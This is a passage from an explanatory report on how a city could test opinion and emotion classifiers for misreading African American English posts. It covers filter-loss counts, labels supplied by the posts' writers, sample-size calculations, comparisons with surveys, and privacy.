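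Speakers of a dialect may also disagree, in which case there is no single true share to estimate. In *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks*, Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić (2026) estimate a separate average for each group of annotators. They tested GPT-5.2 on how offensive people of different ages found Reddit comments. Confidence intervals based on the model's labels alone, without examples in the prompt, contained the human average only 12% of the time, compared with 95% for corrected intervals. Assigning more of the labelling to the age groups that the model predicted worst reduced the error for people over 50 from 5.6 to 5.2 points but raised the average error across age groups from 3.9 to 6.0. A city with a fixed budget may likewise have to choose between a better estimate for AAE speakers and better estimates overall.

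The methods that rely on a hand-labelled sample also require every post to have some chance of being selected. A sample drawn after language filtering excludes the discarded posts, so analysts should draw it before filtering. The sample will still lack posts that the keyword search missed or the platform deleted, and labelling more of the remaining posts will not correct for this.

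## Tests that would reveal misrepresentation

A city can test an opinion tool on the posts it collects before relying on the results. An analyst would count the posts that the filters remove, get trustworthy labels for a sample of posts, compare the tool's error rates between dialects, and check whether the tool recovers a known total. Researchers have tried most of these steps separately, but no published study appears to have followed posts in African American English (AAE) from collection to a known total.

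### Count what each filter removes

The analyst records a dialect score and length for every collected post, then counts how many posts from each dialect group pass each filter. The scoring has to come before the filtering, or the number of posts lost from each group can't be counted. If 850 of 1,000 Standard American English posts pass but only 700 of 1,000 African American English posts do, the relative shortfall is 1 − 700/850, or about 18%.

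This count takes little work because it needs no opinion labels, only someone to read a sample of the rejected posts and confirm that they were in English. Blodgett and O'Connor used 2,500 tweets per dialect in each length band, which is enough to detect a gap of about four percentage points even if a filter rejects half of the posts.

The count misses posts that never reached the analyst. To estimate how many a keyword search misses, the analyst could collect everything a few hundred consenting residents post in a month and have AAE speakers pick out the posts about the bus tax. Posts that the platform deleted would still be missing unless their writers kept copies. The count also can't show whether the missing posts expressed different opinions from the rest.

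### Draw natural posts, including short ones

Next, the analyst takes a random sample of posts from each dialect and length band in the unfiltered collection. Natural posts keep the tone and abbreviations that machine-made paired texts can lose. But people may write about different things in AAE and SAE, so the analyst needs correct labels to tell whether a tool that finds more anger in one set is right.

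Existing tests leave out many short posts. Dorn and colleagues dropped tweets of five or fewer tokens, and Hassan and colleagues kept only tweets of more than ten words. An opinion tool may label short posts anyway, and its error rates on them are unknown.

### Ask the people who wrote them

Speakers of a dialect can disagree about what a post means, so the most direct check on a label is to ask the writer. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had 123 American social media users upload 729 of their own recent posts and label each one by choosing from 27 emotions and "neutral". Other people and five language models from 2023 and 2024 then labelled the posts. For each post, three of the human annotators shared the writer's age group, gender and race, and three differed from the writer in at least two of these.

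The average F-score against the writers' own labels was 0.32 for the matched annotators, 0.28 for the others and 0.40 for the models' majority vote. Matching therefore helped only slightly. The models did better than the matched annotators because they found more of the emotions the writers had labelled (50% compared with 29%), while the same share of their labels was correct (38%).

Some of the disagreement comes from the long list of emotions, which separates joy from excitement. Most of the posts also included images. The researchers matched people by race but did not sort posts by dialect, so the results don't show how well AAE speakers read AAE. Writers' labels also contain errors, since some people chose "neutral" for posts that seemed clearly emotional.

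Collecting labels from both the writers and AAE speakers would help to locate the error. If AAE speakers choose the same label as the writer and the software doesn't, the software has probably misclassified the post. If neither matches the writer's label, the post may not express the feeling clearly enough for any reader. For example, one writer in the study labelled "Introducing Toki!:) He's a ringneck dove" with love, excitement and optimism, and a stranger would be unlikely to name all three.

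### A model from research on gender

In their January 2026 study of gender, Smirnov and colleagues ran a large test with writers' own labels. The 1.7 million posts came from 146,883 users of TalkLife, where people can state their gender and tag their moods, so the researchers did not have to infer either.

The researchers grouped 16 mood tags into five emotions, and those into positive and negative sentiment, for a total of 23 categories. They tested 18 models (six trained classifiers, three word lists and nine large language models), which gives 414 combinations of model and category. Before the analysis, they published a plan that specified the tags, length limits and significance thresholds. The plan did not include the large language models, so those results are exploratory.

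The study separates "valence errors", in which a tool gives a post the opposite sentiment from its writer's tag, from "salience errors", in which it labels an emotional post neutral. This distinction would be useful for dialect too. VADER makes a valence error when it scores "ain't never been good" as positive, and can make a salience error when the emotional word has an unfamiliar spelling.

Error rates were higher for men's posts. In the planned tests, valence errors were significantly more common for men in all 18 comparisons by sentiment, 43 of 45 by emotion and 115 of 144 by mood tag. No comparison found significantly more errors for women. The large language models also made more errors on men's posts. The 414 combinations are not independent confirmations because the sentiment, emotion and mood-tag comparisons reuse the same posts.

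Men may also express emotions less clearly in writing. To check whether human readers had the same difficulty, Smirnov and colleagues used 1,001 descriptions of emotional events by writers of known gender, with the emotion word removed. Annotators' labels were wrong 27.8% of the time for men's texts and 23.6% for women's. Models may learn the bias from human labels, or men's texts may give any reader fewer clues to the emotion, but the study doesn't establish which.

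The possible distortion of later comparisons between groups also varied by mood, with averages from 3.8% for "annoyed" to 23.7% for "excited". An analyst therefore couldn't assume that the effect measured for one mood was the same for another.

### What a dialect version would need

A dialect version would need many AAE posts labeled by their writers. TalkLife licenses its data to researchers, who could score the existing posts for dialect, but the number in AAE is unknown. The published plan would have to fix the dialect score and its cut-off in advance. Otherwise, researchers could try different cut-offs until a gap appeared or disappeared.

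The study would also need emotionally neutral posts. Smirnov and colleagues used only posts with an emotional tag, so their method can detect when software labels a happy post as angry, but not when it labels a neutral post as angry. The method also doesn't count labelling a sad post as angry as an error, because both emotions are negative. It would therefore miss much of the false anger that was the main problem Dorn and colleagues found in AAE.

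Many people write some posts in African American English (AAE) and others in Standard American English (SAE). Comparing the same person's AAE and SAE posts would rule out differences between groups of people, such as how openly they express feelings. The posts could still differ in topic or mood, so the writers' own labels would still be necessary.

### How many posts it takes

The analyst then calculates sensitivity and the false positive rate separately for each dialect and each label. To distinguish two false positive rates, *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub>, the number of posts needed in each group is about

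*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) + *p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)] / (*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>2</sub>)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, meaning a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size if it exists. For rates of 10% and 20%, the formula gives 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.16) / 0.01, or about 196.

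| False positive rates | Posts without the emotion needed per group |
|---|---|
| 25% and 60% (SpanEmo on anger) | 27 |
| 7% and 21% (GPT-4o-mini on anger) | 93 |
| 10% and 20% | 196 |
| 10% and 15% | 683 |
| 10% and 12% | 3,838 |

A few hundred posts can reveal a large gap, but ruling out a small one takes thousands. The stance test by Dubreuil and colleagues had roughly 55 supportive African American English posts per politician, so it could reliably detect only gaps in sensitivity of about 15 points or more.

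These numbers include only posts that truly lack the emotion. If 45% of the AAE posts are angry, as in the Los Angeles sample, the analyst needs about 356 posts to get 196 that are not. Sensitivity is measured on the angry posts, and distinguishing 80% from 90% takes 196 of them per group. If only 12% of posts are angry, the analyst has to label more than 1,600 per group to find that many.

Testing seven emotions at the 5% level gives about a 30% chance of at least one false alarm, if the tests are independent. A stricter threshold of 5%/7 keeps that chance to at most 5%, but raises the number of calm posts needed from 196 to about 312. Posts by the same person also tend to be alike, so they provide less information than posts by different people. If each writer supplies three or four calm posts, with a correlation of 0.1 between them, the original 196 rises to about 245.

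Labels from writers can be cheap to collect. Li and colleagues paid each writer $2.50 for about six usable posts. At that rate, 245 calm posts would take about 75 AAE writers and cost less than $200 before platform fees. Recruiting the writers may be harder, since the researchers struggled to fill some of their demographic groups.

Comparing error rates by dialect can detect posts that a classifier misreads, including when the errors cancel out in a total, but it can't detect posts missing from the sample. Of the 48 studies that TeBlunthuis and colleagues reviewed, 90% reported simple statistics such as proportions, but only 19% explicitly acknowledged that misclassified texts might introduce error.

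### Posts and their writers' survey answers

A survey can supply writers' own labels for their opinions. *(Mis)alignment Between Stance Expressed in Social Media Data and Public Opinion Surveys* (Joseph, Shugars and colleagues, 2021) compared 1,372 tweets by 1,129 people with those people's survey answers about Donald Trump, face masks, lockdowns and COVID-19 vaccines. Five of the researchers, rather than software, read the tweets and judged each writer's stance.

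The readers recognised almost everyone who opposed Trump or supported masks, vaccines or lockdowns, but almost no one who was neutral in the survey. On vaccines, 44% of respondents were neutral. People seemed to tweet mainly once they had made up their minds, so even a tool that read every tweet perfectly would report too few undecided people.

Excluding neutral answers, about 30% of people whose tweets looked pro-mask or pro-vaccine had given the opposite answer in the survey. This figure is inflated because the researchers chose similar numbers of supporters and opponents. In the survey itself, 66% supported masks and 15% opposed them. If readers made errors at the same rates on a sample with those proportions, about 9% of the people who looked pro-mask would be opponents.

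Some people had changed their minds between the survey and the tweet. But people's answers to two surveys agreed with each other more often than their tweets agreed with their survey answers, whatever the time gap, so changes of opinion can't explain all the mismatches. Some tweets also didn't show a position. For example, parents complained about homeschooling during lockdowns that many of them supported.

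More recent research suggests that people hold back. Wang, Carpenetti and colleagues (2026), in *Silence and Noise*, surveyed 390 American social media users and interviewed 20 of them. On average, respondents agreed that their public posts differed from their private views and that they felt pressure to conform, while 29% said they exaggerated their opinions online. One had posted "more mild versions" of their views on Palestine for fear of being called antisemitic. The researchers did not check these self-reports against actual posts.

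Neither study compares dialects, but a study of depression led by Sunny Rai compared racial groups. It used the Facebook posts of 868 people, half of them Black and half white, matched by age and gender, according to Science News' *Language models may miss signs of depression in Black people’s Facebook posts*. MLO's *Analysis of social media language using AI models predicts depression severity* (2024) reports that words associated with depression were about three times as predictive of its severity for white people as for Black people.

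The software may have missed how Black participants expressed depression, or the participants may not have expressed it on Facebook. De Freitas (2024), in *Do “Black individuals” really display no linguistic markers of depression?*, argues that the public setting may explain the result, because people often hide their feelings in public posts and Black people may have extra reasons to do so.

A survey test of a tool that reads AAE would face the same uncertainty. If the tool's results differed from AAE writers' survey answers more often than from SAE writers' answers, the cause could be the tool or a difference in what the two groups post. Having AAE speakers read the posts would help separate these causes. If the tool makes an error that those readers don't, it probably misread the post.

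### Check a known total

The last part of the test compares the tool's total for each group with a total from another source. Adding up the writers' labels gives the true total for the sampled posts, and comparing the tool with it tests only the software. A survey of residents gives the total for the population, and comparing the tool with that also shows the effect of who posts and what they choose to say. The survey would need to ask about dialect as well as race, because people of the same race don't all use the same dialect. A city with a standing panel of residents, as Oshkosh has, could add a question about dialect and ask members for permission to read their posts.

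*Estimating geographic subjective well-being from Twitter* (Jaidka, Giorgi and colleagues, 2020) compared more than a billion tweets with 1.73 million responses to Gallup surveys across 1,208 American counties. In counties where tweets contained more positive words, as counted by the popular word list LIWC, residents tended to report lower life satisfaction (a correlation of −0.21).

The words "lol", "love" and "good" caused much of the problem. They made up about a quarter of the positive words, and people used them more in counties with lower well-being. Removing them changed LIWC's correlation with happiness from −0.13 to 0.13. The misleading positive words were especially common in the South and Southeast. The researchers attribute this to regional and socioeconomic differences in language, but they did not measure dialect.

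Among 2,321 Facebook users who answered the same survey questions, use of LIWC's positive words had only a slight positive correlation with well-being (0.04). A tool can therefore pass a weak test on individuals and still rank places in the wrong order.

A tool can also pass the check on totals for the wrong reason. A model that Jaidka and colleagues trained on the Gallup results matched them best, with correlations of 0.51 to 0.64. Such a model can succeed by learning which words are common in prosperous places, and a tool could likewise pass by inferring opinions from dialect.

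Errors can also cancel out in one total, so the analyst should check several topics or months. Comparison with a survey total can reveal the effect of posts missing from the collected data, such as deleted posts, but it can't identify which loss caused the difference.

### Old tweets and older models

Many of the AAE tests share the same tweets. Groenwold and colleagues, Hassan and colleagues, Roy and Javed, and *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) all used the collection that Blodgett's group built from tweets sent in 2013. When these studies agree, they may therefore be repeating one result from one platform and period. The Los Angeles tweets end in November 2014. Slang has changed since all these tweets were sent, and newer models may have been trained on them.

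Researchers also still use older scoring tools. The 2026 study used VADER to compare AAE written by people with AAE generated by language models, and GPT-4o's text scored as more positive than people's (0.26 compared with 0.14). GPT-4o's text may really be more positive, but VADER can miss words with dialect spellings, so part of the difference could come from how GPT-4o and people spell AAE.

The models in these tests, such as GPT-4o-mini, are also older or smaller than the best ones now available. One reason is privacy. Smirnov and colleagues used only open-weight models, the largest with 30 billion parameters, and ran them on their own computers so that no outside company would receive users' posts. Writers who supply their own posts could agree to let commercial models process them.

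### Privacy and dialect labels

Testing by dialect creates sensitive records. If a city stores a dialect label for each account, somebody could use it to guess a resident's race or neighbourhood. Linking posts to survey answers adds political opinions or health information to the record. Joseph and colleagues labelled the tweets themselves instead of sending them to crowd workers, and paraphrased tweets in their paper because readers could trace exact quotations. They also withheld the tweets and most of the survey data, so other researchers can't check the results on the same data.

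One reply is that the test doesn't need to identify anyone. An analyst can score a post's dialect density from its words alone, add that post's result to the count for its group, and delete the score. The published results would contain error rates for groups of posts without labeling any person.

This method works well for long posts but poorly for short ones. "Pass it already" could come from a speaker of either dialect, and a five-word AAE post may contain none of the features on a researcher's list. Using the writer's other posts would help, but that means profiling the person, which the method was supposed to avoid. Automatic detection also makes mistakes. *Analysis of LLM as a grammatical feature tagger for African American English* found that unrelated features of a text influenced language models' judgements about whether it contained AAE grammar.

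Volunteers could instead mark which of their own posts are in AAE. This would cover short posts without requiring guesses about the writer, but volunteers may post differently from other writers.
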